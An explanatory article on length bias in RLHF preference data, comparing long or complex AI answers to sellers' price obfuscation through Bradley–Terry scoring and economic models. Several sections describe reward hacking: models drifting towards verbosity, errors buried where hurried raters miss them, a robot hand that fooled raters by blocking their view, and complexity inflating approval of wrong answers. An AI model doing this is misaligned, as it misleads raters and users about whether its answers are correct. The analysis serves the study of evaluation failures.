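# Length and complexity in AI answers: do they inform raters or obfuscate?

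## What are length bias and obfuscation?

Companies improve AI chatbots partly by showing people two answers to the same question and recording which one they choose. Length bias is a tendency to choose answers of one length, usually the longer ones, more often than their quality justifies. The term obfuscation comes from economics, where it describes sellers making prices and products hard to understand. Both ideas are relevant when a long answer wins approval it does not deserve.

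A rater, a person who judges AI answers, usually by choosing the better of two, might be shown two answers to this question: "A jacket costs 80 euros after a 20% discount; what did it cost before?" The first answer is two sentences long: "The jacket cost 96 euros. Add the 20% back onto 80 and you have the original price." The second fills a page with a heading, an explanation of percentages, five numbered steps, a table of common discounts and a tip about returns policies. Its fourth step also adds 20% of 80 to 80 and gets 96. Both answers are wrong because the discount came off the original price, so 80 is four fifths of it and the jacket cost 100 euros. A hurried rater may be more likely to miss the error in the long answer, where it is one line among many, most of them true, than in the short one, where it is half the text.

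Raters are often in a hurry. One who worked on Google's Gemini models told the Guardian that her time limit had shrunk from 30 minutes a task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more (her account is reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that raters are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. Some apparently used AI to do the work. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a 404 Media report about the people who rate answers for OpenAI, under a headline saying they cheated with AI.

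### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Each choice becomes training material in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's (2025) textbook on theubject, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Then they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

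The comparisons, known as preference data, each consist of a question, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. Some developers let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers usually reduce this mark to a simple choice. The data don't include the rater's reason, so someone who checked the arithmetic and someone who liked the headings leave identical entries. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns against treating these entries as ground truth, because people make the judgments under time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

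To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assigns every answer a hidden score (a latent "strength", in the wording of *Users as Annotators* (2025)) and ties the chance of winning to the gap between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

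Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the page about the jacket scores 2 and the two-sentence answer scores 1. The formula then gives the page a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same chance, because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Developers train the reward model by working backwards from the raters' choices to the scores that make those choices most probable. For each comparison, they compute a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model scores the long answer one point higher, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the long answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the short one. Reducing the total penalty over thousands of comparisons fits the scores to the raters' habits,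 whatever those are. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 73 times in 100, the best fit puts the longer answer about one point ahead.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists know this formula as the binary logit, a standard model of a choice between two options. According to the survey, the fitted score approximates people's preferences, while the true reward stays unobserved, and pooling many raters does not recover a neutral "human preference". Length can therefore outweigh correctness in the score. Suppose, with invented figures, that being right adds 0.8 points to an answer's score and being a page long adds 1. A long wrong answer then scores 0.2 points above a short right one, and the formula predicts that raters will prefer it about 55% of the time.

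The reward model is usually a language model with a new last stage that outputs a single number for a question and its answer. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) expresses this number as a weighted sum of the model's internal features of the text, plus a constant. Any feature that correlates with an answer being preferred can gain weight in that sum, and length is an easy one for the model to pick up.

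In the last step, the answering model writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the answering model to make high-scoring text more probable and low-scoring text less probable. If the model writes four answers to the jacket question, two short ones that score 1 and two long ones that score 2, the average score is 1.5. An algorithm that compares each answer with the average will make the long answers more likely and the short ones less likely, even if all four give the same price of 96 euros. Developers normally subtract a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which slows the drift but doesn't change its direction.

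Developers often use a language model, called an AI judge, instead of a human rater to compare or grade answers. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt in which developers tell such a judge to consider depth and level of detail and, a few lines later, to ignore length.

### Length, padding, density, formatting and difficulty

"Long" is a loose word for several things that come apart. Length is a count of words or characters. Padding is the extra words that add no information relevant to the question. Density is the number of distinct claims or reasoning steps in a given length of text. Formatting covers lists, headings, bold type and emojis, and format bias is a preference for these that quality does not justify. Difficulty of reading is the effort that a reader needs to understand the text precisely, so it depends on the reader as well. Five correct answers to the jacket question show how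 a text can be high on one and low on another:

| Answer | Length | Padding | Density | Formatting | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "100 euros, since 80 is four fifths of it." | Short | None | Medium | None | Low |
| The same sentence between a greeting, a restatement of the question and an offer of more help | Longer | Much | Low | None | Low |
| The same sentence in bold under a heading | Short | None | Medium | Heavy | Low |
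| "p = s/(1 − d) = 80/0.8 = 100" | Short | None | High | None | High without algebra |
| A page that solves the sum, checks it by taking 20% off 100, and explains why adding 20% to 80 fails | Long | Little | Medium | None | Low |

Researchers draw these distinctions differently. Lambert uses "chattiness" for length, heavy formatting and emojis together, since they often occur together in practice. In Lambert's example, two versions of the Tülu 3 model explain RLHF, and the version with preference training gives similar information with more words, structure and formatting. Liu and colleagues treat length, verbosity (unnecessary detail or repetition), formatting and emoji use as four separate attributes, and they vary each with its own rewrites. For length, they expand or contract an answer. For verbosity, they subtract the effect of a matched control rewrite to remove changes that any rewriting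 would cause. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) relies on simple counts of characters (for length), line breaks (for paragraphs), exclamation marks, and the double asterisks that produce bold type. Padding is hard to count this way because somebody must first decide what is relevant to the question.

Because of the case in the last row of the table, a preference for longer answers is not automatically a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among those that raters choose, but some of them may have deserved to win. Measuring bias therefore requires an independent measure of quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses pairs in which the better answer is already known. It defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer, minus the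 judge's accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge who scores 80% on the first set and 60% on the second has a length bias of 20 points, and a negative figure would mean a preference for shorter answers. Since informative answers also tend to be longer, the paper measures bias towards informativeness separately.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) holds correctness fixed. It uses grade-school maths questions because a correct answer can be minimal or hundreds of words long (477 on average in the verbose version). The paper's target is that length should not affect the score when correctness is the same, so that verbosity alone cannot lift a wrong answer above a right one. That standard is sensible for maths but poorer for a question about how to appeal against a parking fine, where the longer of two correct answers can be more useful.

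### Obfuscation, and what "strategic" means

The economists Ellison and Ellison, in *Search and Obfuscation in a Technologically Changing Retail Environment*, define obfuscation as basically any action by a seller that makes it harder for customers to find out prices and attributes. In one of their examples, the first nine products in an Amazon search for ibuprofen share one active ingredient but differ in strength, package size and packaging, which makes sorting them by price meaningless. In another, mattress makers give essentially identical products a different model number for each shop. Ellison and Wolitzky (2012), in *A search cost model of obfuscation*, treat obfuscation as an increase in the time customers need. For example, a bank that writes a more complicated list of fees makes customers take longer to work out the monthly bill.

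This usage combines two ideas that are useful to separate when discussing written answers. Complexity is any property of a message that makes it harder to understand precisely. Obfuscation is complexity that benefits the sender by making the truth harder to find. A dense but honest proof is complex and hides nothing. The tip about returns policies in the long answer about the jacket wastes the rater's time, but it contributes to obfuscation only if it helps the answer win approval that the rater would have withheld on finding the mistake. Ellison and Ellison's wording is broader because it refers only to the buyer's costs.

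A shop's payoff is its profit, and the nearest equivalent for a language model in training is the score that the developers maximise. The model's behaviour can be strategic in the sense that the developers' algorithm selects it because it raises approval, which requires no conscious intent. Casper and colleagues describe an example that doesn't involve language. Researchers used human feedback on flat images to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference. Training made these movements more frequent because they looked like grasping and so earned approval.

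The same thing could happen to the jacket. Suppose a model sometimes states its error in the first line and sometimes in the fourth step, and raters catch it more often in the first line. Raters will then approve answers with the later error more often, the reward model will learn to score such answers higher, and training will make them more common. None of this requires an aim to hide the error.

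Casper and colleagues trace the problem to the training signal. The reward model learns from approval rather than from a true measure of what is good, so a model can exploit the difference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, describes how training shifts probability towards outputs that the stand-in measure scores highly, even where the real objective suffers. The survey sorts the failures into four levels. Verbosity belongs to the simplest, the amplification of surface traits, and manipulation of the judge is two levels higher. A model could therefore obfuscate, in the economists' sense, without any representation of the rater it misleads.

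### Three explanations

If raters do favour the page over the two sentences, at least three explanations are available.

Long answers may inform readers better because they contain more of what readers need, are right more often, or show working that readers can check. If so, the preference for long answers is at least partly justified, and the justified part is not a bias.

Lambert suggests that long answers can feel more thorough, helpful or even trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. On this account, length raises the ratings of right and wrong answers alike, without making raters worse at finding mistakes.

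Long answers may also hide errors. The rater would have rejected the page if they had noticed the error in the fourth step, but the surrounding text made them less likely to notice it. Of the three explanations, only this one amounts to obfuscation.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by measuring discrimination, which is how much more often raters accept right answers than wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, raters accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when the answers are short, so discrimination is 50 percentage points. If length merely pleases raters, longer answers might raise acceptance to 95% and 45%, leaving discrimination at 50 points. If length hides errors, acceptance of wrong answers might rise to 70% while acceptance of right ones stays at 90%, reducing discrimination to 20 points. If the extra text helps raters check the working, discrimination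 should rise.

Ordinary preference data cannot separate these cases, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats a win for the longer answer the same way whatever the rater's reason. More than one explanation can also hold for the same answer. A reader can learn something about percentages from a page, be impressed by it and still miss the 96. The right remedy depends on the mixture. Developers can correct the scores for length and lose little if length only pleases raters, but the same correction throws away something useful if length informs them. If length hides errors, the correction may leave them as hard to find as before, since a short, dense answer can hide a mistake too.

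## Why do sellers make information hard to use?

A standard argument in economics implies that sellers of good products should disclose everything clearly, which forces the other sellers to do the same. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* considers a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal each piece but cannot misreport any, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising.

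Suppose five sellers have products worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 euros, and each can prove its product's value at no cost. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, they will pay 30 euros for it, so the sellers of the two best products do better by proving their value. The average among the silent sellers then drops to 20 euros, so the seller of the 30-euro product also proves its value. That lowers the average to 15 euros, and the seller of the 20-euro product does the same. Only the seller of the 10-euro product has no reason to prove its value, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's product is worth 10 euros. Economists call this process unravelling.

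The argument holds only if sellers cannot lie, communication costs nothing, and buyers notice when something is missing and assume the worst. Milgrom also writes that, without extra assumptions, the form of a signal is "theoretically irrelevant to its ability to convey information". In this sense, a bank that prints all its fees in a forty-page booklet has concealed nothing. The faulty step in the page-long answer about the jacket isn't concealed either, since anyone can read it, though the answer breaks the rule against lying by giving a false price. Presentation does matter in models of obfuscation, in some because reading takes time and in others because buyers don't know what to look for.

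### Raising the price and wasting time together

Shops as a group profit when comparing prices is slow. Sara Ellison's *Price search and obfuscation* explains this with a model that Peter Diamond published in 1971. Suppose every shop charges 50 euros, and visiting another shop takes time that a customer values at one euro. One shop can raise its price to 50.50, because nobody already inside will leave to save 50 cents. The other shops can do the same, and prices keep rising until they reach the monopoly price, which is what a single seller would charge.

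It's harder to see why any one shop would waste its own customers' time. Customers have already spent that time when they see the price, and they can't get it back by leaving. Ellison and Wolitzky ask why shops that could agree to waste time together wouldn't simply agree on a higher price.

Their answer is a model with several shops that sell the same product to two types of buyer. A fraction $\mu$ of buyers have no search costs and learn every price automatically. The rest visit shops one at a time. A visit to shop 1 takes $\tau + t_1$ minutes, where $\tau$ is the unavoidable part and $t_1$ is the time that the shop adds. Buyers know roughly how much time shops tend to add, but they discover a particular shop's delay only by going there. Spending a total of $t$ minutes on shopping costs a buyer $g(t)$, so a second visit costs:

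$$g(2\tau + t_1 + t_2) - g(\tau + t_1)$$

If every minute costs the same, $t_1$ cancels out and the first shop's delay has no effect on the decision to try another. Ellison and Wolitzky assume instead that $g$ is convex, meaning that each further minute costs more than the one before, as it might for a shopper who is running out of time. For example, if $t$ minutes of shopping cost $t^2/100$ euros and each visit lasted 10 minutes, the first visit would cost 1 euro and the second 3. If the first shop stretched its visit to 20 minutes, a 10-minute visit to the second would cost 5 euros, 2 more than without the delay.

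Suppose the highest price in the market is below the monopoly price. Buyers who know all the prices go elsewhere, so the shop charging the highest price sells only to people with search costs who happened to visit it first. If those people are barely willing to stay, a higher price alone would drive them out. But if the shop also adds a little delay, it can raise its price slightly and still keep them. Ellison and Wolitzky call this combination a double deviation, and it is profitable as long as the highest price is below the monopoly price, even if $g$ is only very slightly convex.

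An example with invented figures shows how large the result can be. Two shops sell the same drill, which costs them nothing to make. Nobody will pay more than 100 euros, and half the buyers know both prices. A shop that charges 100 sells only to its half of the uninformed buyers, a quarter of the whole market, and so earns 25 euros per buyer in the market. Shops will use lower prices too only if those earn the same amount. With $N$ shops and a monopoly price of $p^m$, this requires:

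$$p\left[\frac{1-\mu}{N} + \mu\,(1-F(p))^{N-1}\right] = \frac{1-\mu}{N}\,p^m$$

Here $F(p)$ is the chance that a shop charges less than $p$. For the two drill shops, the equation gives prices spread between 33 and 100 euros, averaging about 55. If every buyer knew both prices, competition would push prices down to the production cost of zero.

A buyer who finds the drill at 100 euros can therefore expect to save about 45 by trying the other shop. To keep her, the shops must make a second visit cost her at least 45 euros in time, but if the first visit costs more than that, she will stay at home. With the squared time cost and equal delays at both shops, each visit must last between 39 and 67 minutes. If 10 of those minutes are unavoidable, each shop wastes between 29 and 57 minutes of her time.

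The unavoidable time $\tau$ does not appear in the price equation. If a better website cut it from 10 minutes to 5, the range for wasted time would move up by 5 minutes and prices would not change. Ellison and Wolitzky consider this complete offset extreme and suggest that real obfuscation is limited because it takes cleverness and money. When they add a cost of obfuscating to the model, the cheapest shops do none and the most expensive shop does the most. Among the shops in between, a higher price can go with less obfuscation, so a regulator cannot identify the worst offenders from prices.

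### A slow first visit as a warning about the next

Ellison and Wolitzky's second mechanism works even when buyers mind every minute equally, because it depends on buyers not knowing how long a visit takes when the seller doesn't prolong it. Suppose a homeowner asks a builder for a quote on a new kitchen, and the discussion takes three hours. The builder may have prolonged it, but she sees only the total time, so she may conclude that kitchens are slow to price and that the next builder will need as long.

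Buyers in this model allow for the time that sellers usually waste. If builders usually spend three hours on a quote that needs only two, the homeowner subtracts the wasted hour. If one builder stopped wasting time and finished in two hours, she would still subtract an hour and conclude that a quote needs only one. She would then expect the next quote to take less time than it really does, which would make her more likely to get another quote. Builders therefore keep wasting the hour even though homeowners already allow for it.

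Sellers also waste more of buyers' time than they need to. The delay has to be long enough to keep customers from leaving even when the job turns out to be the simplest possible, so it is longer than necessary for almost every job. This can lower prices, because buyers who expect such long delays won't ask for a quote if prices are also high. Ellison and Wolitzky find that buyers can still be worse off, because the lost time outweighs the saving.

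### Other things that buyers fail to do

Real shops use more varied methods than wasting shoppers' time, as the shops in these models do. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) studied small retailers that sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a price-comparison website. Pricewatch at first ranked offers by item price alone, and it was not uncommon for retailers to list a memory module at $1 and add $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch then made every retailer offer ground shipping for at most $11. One retailer stated on its website that such orders had low priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Others charged 20% of the price for returns, or ticked the boxes for upgrades in advance. In a few cases, the researchers could not find the advertised price on the retailer's own site.

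Buyers on Pricewatch compared listed prices closely. Ellison and Ellison estimate that a 1% increase in the price of the cheapest modules cut one retailer's sales of them by 20% or more. Buyers could not easily compare anything else, because they could not search the list by quality or terms of sale. With customers this sensitive to price, a simple pricing rule predicts markups of 3% to 6%, but the retailer's average markup was about 12%. That fits the idea that obfuscation protects profits, but it's not a clean test, because the rule applies to shops with a single product and the cost figures come from one firm.

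Some of the extra profit may not depend on buyers' ignorance. Ellison and Ellison point out that a lower list price attracts a disproportionate number of "cheapskates" who never buy the upgrade. Retailers therefore hesitate to cut prices, even if every buyer correctly guesses what the upgrade costs.

*Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) models financial firms that complicate their prices, which stops some buyers from learning the market's prices. According to Ellison and Wolitzky's account, buyers see roughly how complex the market is overall and then decide whether to learn every price or none, so one firm's complexity also discourages its rivals' customers from learning prices. As competition increases in the model, firms tend to add complexity rather than become more transparent.

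In Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, some buyers make a different mistake by never thinking about part of the price. For example, ink costs far more than the printer over the years, but only 3% of owners in a survey the paper cites said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Rational buyers would assume that a hidden price is high, and unravelling would start again, but buyers who haven't thought about ink make no assumption about its price.

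An honest competitor may fail to win these buyers by warning them. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing and explain it with a hypothetical example about hotels. A room costs Hilton 100 euros (dollars in the original) to provide. Hilton advertises it at 80 and makes up the other 20 on parking, telephone calls and room service. A rival called Transparent charges 100 with no extras and tells everyone about Hilton's extra charges. But a guest who has heard the warning can book at Hilton, avoid the extras and pay 80. Even if she counts the inconvenience of avoiding them as a 10-euro cost, Hilton costs her 90 in all, which is still less than Transparent. The warning therefore wins Transparent no guests, though it costs Hilton money.

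They also work out when hiding the extras is more profitable than showing them. A hotel that hides them can collect 20 euros from each unaware guest and nothing from the others. A hotel that shows them can charge everyone at most 10 euros, because guests would rather go to the trouble of avoiding the extras than pay more. Hiding is therefore more profitable if more than half the guests are unaware. In general, the share of unaware buyers must exceed the cost of avoiding the extra divided by the highest price a seller can charge for it.

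Spiegler (2005), in *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations*, studies buyers who look at too little information. Someone choosing a bank might check the fee for one random service, such as foreign transfers, and pick the bank that charges least for it. Suppose each service produces one unit of value for the bank and customer to divide, and two banks give customers shares that are spread evenly from none to all of it across their services. A third bank that gives customers half the value on every service beats both of them a quarter of the time and keeps the other half, so it earns 0.125. If it instead gives away all the value on half its services and none on the rest, it wins half the time. Its customers still get half the value on average, so its profit doubles to 0.25.

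More competition doesn't help these buyers. In Spiegler's equilibrium, they receive half the value on average however many banks there are, and adding banks only makes the terms more uneven. If everyone checks the same service, banks instead offer excellent terms on it, and terrible terms on the others if buyers ignore them.

### How far a rater resembles a buyer

None of these economists writes about AI, so applying their models to raters is an analogy. Each of the buyers' failures has a plausible counterpart:

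| Model | What the buyer fails to do | What a rater might fail to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ellison and Wolitzky | Visit another shop after a slow first visit | Check the second answer after a long first one |
| Ellison and Ellison | Compare terms that the price list omits | Compare anything that doesn't show at a glance |
| Carlin | Learn the prices at all | Check either answer before choosing |
| Gabaix and Laibson | Think of the extra charge | Think of looking up a cited source |
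| Spiegler | Look at more than one service per bank | Verify more than one claim per answer |

Ellison and Wolitzky's first mechanism fits raters with a time limit well. If a rater has 15 minutes per task, the disutility of time is as convex as it can be, because the rater can't go past the limit. If the first answer takes 12 minutes to check, 3 are left for the second.

The analogy then weakens, because Ellison and Wolitzky's customers cannot see a delay coming, whereas raters usually have both answers in front of them and can start with the shorter one. Ellison and Wolitzky discuss a model by Chris Wilson in which customers do see the delays in advance. Many visit the quicker shop first, but a slow shop can still benefit because its rival responds by raising prices. Raters pay no price, so a long answer cannot benefit in this way. Density is harder to judge at a glance than length, so a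 short answer packed with reasoning steps may resemble the hidden delay more closely than a long answer does. A rater who has struggled through such an answer may expect the other one to be just as hard.

Raters also differ from shoppers in what happens when they stop. A shop benefits from tiring out a customer because she buys from it when she gives up searching. A rater who runs out of time still has to choose between two answers and may pick the one they haven't checked. Whether a time-consuming answer benefits therefore depends on what raters do when they are unsure, which the shopping models don't specify.

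Customers can also stay at home, which limits how much of their time shops can waste. Ellison and Wolitzky note that Bank of America wouldn't profit from cutting its telephone staff to one person, since callers would hang up. Raters can stop checking, but they usually still have to choose one of the answers, just as buyers in Spiegler's basic model have to choose one of the banks. Spiegler's result about popular services also applies to raters. If most raters check the final figure and few check the references, training will improve the figures and do much less for the references.

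The biggest difference is that a shop benefits directly from a high price and obfuscates to keep it, whereas training doesn't reward a model's errors in themselves. Errors are the nearest equivalent of a high price because they harm the people who rely on the answer, but a right answer that looks equally good gets the same score. So one half of the double deviation, the incentive to raise the price, has no equivalent in training. Pressure to hide errors would arise mainly on questions that the model often gets wrong, where few right answers compete with the wrong ones.

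### What takes the place of competition?

A monopolist in Ellison and Wolitzky's model has no reason to obfuscate, because its customers have no other shop to visit. An AI developer's situation is different because the answers that a rater compares compete with each other, even when they come from the same language model. As with the two long and two short answers about the jacket, training makes a feature that wins comparisons more common even if no rival company exists.

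Only the human raters in this process are short of time. A reward model processes both texts in full and has no deadline, so it can reproduce the effects of hurried reading only if they are already present in the choices it learned from.

A developer is more like Pricewatch than like a shop. In the longer, earlier version of their study, Ellison and Ellison (2004) describe a search engine investing to make comparison easier while retailers invest to make it harder. Better technology can help either side, so its overall effect on buyers is uncertain. Developers also want accurate comparisons, and they can give raters more time or teach them what to check. The curse of debiasing does not stop them, because they have no revenue from hidden charges to lose if raters become better informed. But training may favour whatever raters still overlook, much as retailers turned to slow delivery once Pricewatch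 had capped the shipping fee.

Some raters grade a single answer instead of comparing two. They have no second answer to neglect, so Ellison and Wolitzky's mechanisms give no reason to waste their time. An answer that is hard to check could still get a higher grade if raters approve what they cannot verify. Economists study this possibility with models of one sender persuading one receiver.

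## When can complexity persuade a reader who knows it may be deliberate?

If readers rejected every text they suspected of being needlessly complicated, no sender would gain by complicating anything. Perez-Richet and Prady (2012), in *Complicating to Persuade?*, use a model to explain why a reader who makes no error of reasoning may still approve such a text. Their examples are the rating agencies that accepted complicated financial products before the 2008 crisis and the auditors who were complacent about Enron's accounts.

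### Which mistake costs more

A sender has a product that is good with probability $p$ and otherwise bad. Everyone knows $p$, but only the sender knows whether this product is good. The sender describes it in a report and chooses the report's complexity. The receiver sees the complexity, decides how well to understand the report, and then approves or rejects the product. Understanding takes effort, and complexity makes each further bit of understanding take more effort. The sender wants approval whether the product is good or bad. The receiver loses $w_v$ by approving a bad product and $w_r$ by rejecting a good one.

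Approving without reading would cost her $(1-p)w_v$ on average, and rejecting without reading would cost her $p\,w_r$. She has a validation bias if approving is the cheaper of the two:

$$(1-p)\,w_v < p\,w_r$$

Adding $p\,w_v$ to both sides and dividing by $w_v + w_r$ turns this into a threshold for $p$:

$$p > \frac{w_v}{w_v + w_r}$$

The word "bias" doesn't mean prejudice here. It describes which way a sensible person would decide if she had to decide blind.

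Suppose a rater passes or fails one answer at a time, from a model that is right 70% of the time. If the penalty for either mistake is 1, the average penalty is 0.3 for approving unread and 0.7 for rejecting unread, so she leans towards approval, as she would at any accuracy above 50%. If the penalty for a wrong approval is 3, the average for approving unread rises to 0.9 while the average for rejecting stays at 0.7. She then leans towards rejection unless accuracy is above 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

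These are the losses of the person who decides. A rater whom nobody audits may lose almost nothing by approving a wrong drug dose, even though it may seriously harm the patient. The stakes do seem to affect how people check. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), AI users accepted low-stakes outputs more readily than high-stakes ones.

### Why good and bad senders write alike

Perez-Richet and Prady assume that a bad sender can choose any level of complexity that a good sender can. Under that assumption, both kinds of sender always end up at the same level, and the receiver learns nothing from complexity itself. If good senders wrote simple reports and bad senders wrote complex ones, the receiver could approve the simple reports and reject the rest without reading any of them. Bad senders would then start writing simple reports too, to get approved.

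Many levels of complexity are possible. Every good product has a natural level, at which its sender can describe it most easily. Complexity inflation means that both good and bad senders write above that level. Perez-Richet and Prady single out the level that good senders like best. They reason that if good senders move to a level they prefer, and the receiver interprets the move correctly, bad senders must follow or reveal that they are bad.

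In *Strategic Complexity*, a discussion of a related model, the finance economist Andrey Malenko (2018) doubts that good senders would stay as complex as bad ones. Malenko points out that voters can see how many pages a bill has, so a good sender could stand out by being clear, since a bad sender has more to lose from clarity. Perez-Richet and Prady rule this out because a bad sender who copies a clear report still has some chance of approval, which is better than certain rejection. That chance shrinks as clear reports become easier to judge. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, the published version of the model Malenko discussed, Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023) prove that if buyers can judge a simple product perfectly, sellers make only good products and keep them simple.

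A language model can easily write a wrong answer in the same style as a right one. Whether clear writing exposes the error depends on the question. A rater can easily spot an error in a two-line answer about a discounted jacket, but may be unsure whether even the clearest possible answer to a hard legal question is right.

### Lower standards for harder texts

After reading, the receiver has an impression of the product, which may be favourable or unfavourable. She approves if the impression is good enough. At the dividing line,

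$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\lambda = \frac{w_v}{w_r}$$

where $\lambda$ is the chance of getting that impression from a good product divided by the chance of getting it from a bad one. For the rater who faces 70% accuracy and equal costs, $\lambda$ is 3/7. She therefore rejects an answer only if her impression is at least 2.3 times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one.

A rater who leans towards approval needs a very bad impression of an answer to justify rejecting it. One odd-looking step can be enough in a clear text, but it is weak evidence in a text she has barely followed, because right answers would also look odd to her. She therefore approves more answers when she can't follow them, while a rater who leans towards rejection approves fewer. If the penalty for a wrong approval is 3, the second rater needs an impression at least 1.3 times as likely to come from a right answer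 as from a wrong one, and a text she can't follow rarely gives her that.

When the receiver leans towards approval, complexity therefore makes a good sender's product harder to recognise as good, but it also makes the receiver less selective. Validation bias alone doesn't determine which effect is larger, so a further condition is needed before complexity is sure to inflate.

Perez-Richet and Prady work this out for impressions that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average impression is $a$ for a good product and $-a$ for a bad one, so $a$ measures how well the receiver can tell them apart. Applying their formulas to the rater who faces 70% accuracy gives these approval rates:

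| Understanding ($a$) | Right answers approved, equal costs | Wrong answers approved, equal costs | Right answers approved, wrong approval costs 3 | Wrong answers approved, wrong approval costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 4% | 97% | 2% |
| 1 | 92% | 28% | 81% | 13% |
| 0.65 | 90% | 50% | 68% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 75% | 53% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 97% | 33% | 20% |

With equal costs, approval of right answers falls at first as understanding gets worse, reaches its lowest point at 0.65, and then rises again. If even the clearest answer gives the rater an understanding of only 0.65, any added complexity helps right answers as well as wrong ones. The general condition, with $a_{\max}$ for the best understanding that a receiver can reach, is:

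$$a_{\max} < \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p\,w_r}{(1-p)\,w_v}}$$

Complexity inflates if at least half of the bad products would be approved even when the receiver understands as well as possible, though it can also inflate when fewer would. A right answer has a 92% chance of approval at an understanding of 1, and a 99% chance if added complexity lowers understanding to 0.2. Perez-Richet and Prady also assume that approval is valuable enough for senders to take part and that simplifying a report below its natural level of complexity takes resources.

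If the penalty for a wrong approval is 3, approval of right answers falls steadily from 97% to 33% as the reader's understanding gets worse. Good senders therefore want to be as clear as they can, and bad senders have to copy them.

More complexity always leaves the rater worse off. In the table's equal-costs case, discrimination drops from 95 percentage points to 2. Knowing about the tactic doesn't protect her, because approving is still her best choice once she has the complex text. Complexity also harms everyone else if they lean less towards approval than she does, as users would if wrong answers harmed them more than the rater. If users leaned towards approval more strongly than the rater, her leniency could help them.

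In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, a buyer can see that a product is complex but not whether the seller made it so, which allows good and bad sellers to behave differently. When buyers expect most products to be bad, all sellers simplify, including those with bad products, who can make a sale only if a buyer misreads the evidence in their favour. When buyers are very optimistic, all sellers add complexity, because even a good product can make a poor impression by accident. When expectations are in between, good products are simple and bad ones are complex. Raters are often in the same position as these buyers, because they may not know how long an answer needed to be.

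### Senders who don't know whether they are right

The sender in Perez-Richet and Prady's model knows the product's quality, but a language model may have little indication of whether its answer is right.

Malenko sketches a simpler model that fits this case better. A product is worth 1 to the receiver if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and the sender knows no more about its quality than she does. The sender chooses how complex to make the product, which determines how noisy the receiver's evidence will be. If 70% of products are good, accepting one without evidence is worth 0.4 to her on average. When her alternative is worth less than 0.4, she would accept without evidence, so the sender makes the product as complex as possible. When her alternative is worth 0.5, the sender makes the product fully transparent, and she accepts the 70% that are good.

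This version doesn't need the further condition. Good senders in Perez-Richet and Prady's model sometimes limit complexity because clarity helps them, but a sender who can't tell whether its answers are right cares only about the overall approval rate. In the table with equal costs, that rate rises from 70% to 98% as understanding falls from 2 to 0.2. If this carries over to training, a validation bias among raters could be enough to favour complexity. This is an inference from two economic models, neither of which is about AI.

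### What happens as models become more accurate?

We can also infer that more accurate models can make raters easier to persuade with complexity, because accuracy is the $p$ in the threshold. When the penalty for a wrong approval is 3, a rater who leans towards rejection at 70% accuracy leans towards approval at 80%, even though the rater and the penalties are the same.

The further condition also becomes easier to meet as accuracy rises. With equal costs, the limit on understanding rises from 0.65 at 70% accuracy to 1.05 at 90%. A rater whose understanding stays at 1 approves 28% of wrong answers at 70% accuracy and 54% at 90%. She is still better off with the more accurate model because it gives fewer wrong answers, and the ones she approves fall from 8.5% of all answers to 5.4%. The danger is greatest for whoever receives one of the remaining errors, and for training that uses those approvals.

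Perez-Richet and Prady expect optimism about products and a sender's good reputation to encourage complexity. Asriyan and colleagues find that when sellers' interests move closer to buyers', products become better and more complex, because buyers trust the sellers more. So if a better model gave more complex answers, that would not show that its answers had become worse.

People who check AI output can also become less careful once it seems reliable. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* examined a system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started verifying again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI in high-loss fields, adds that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. It also cites Bastani and Cachon's result that supervisors need more pay to stay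 vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate.

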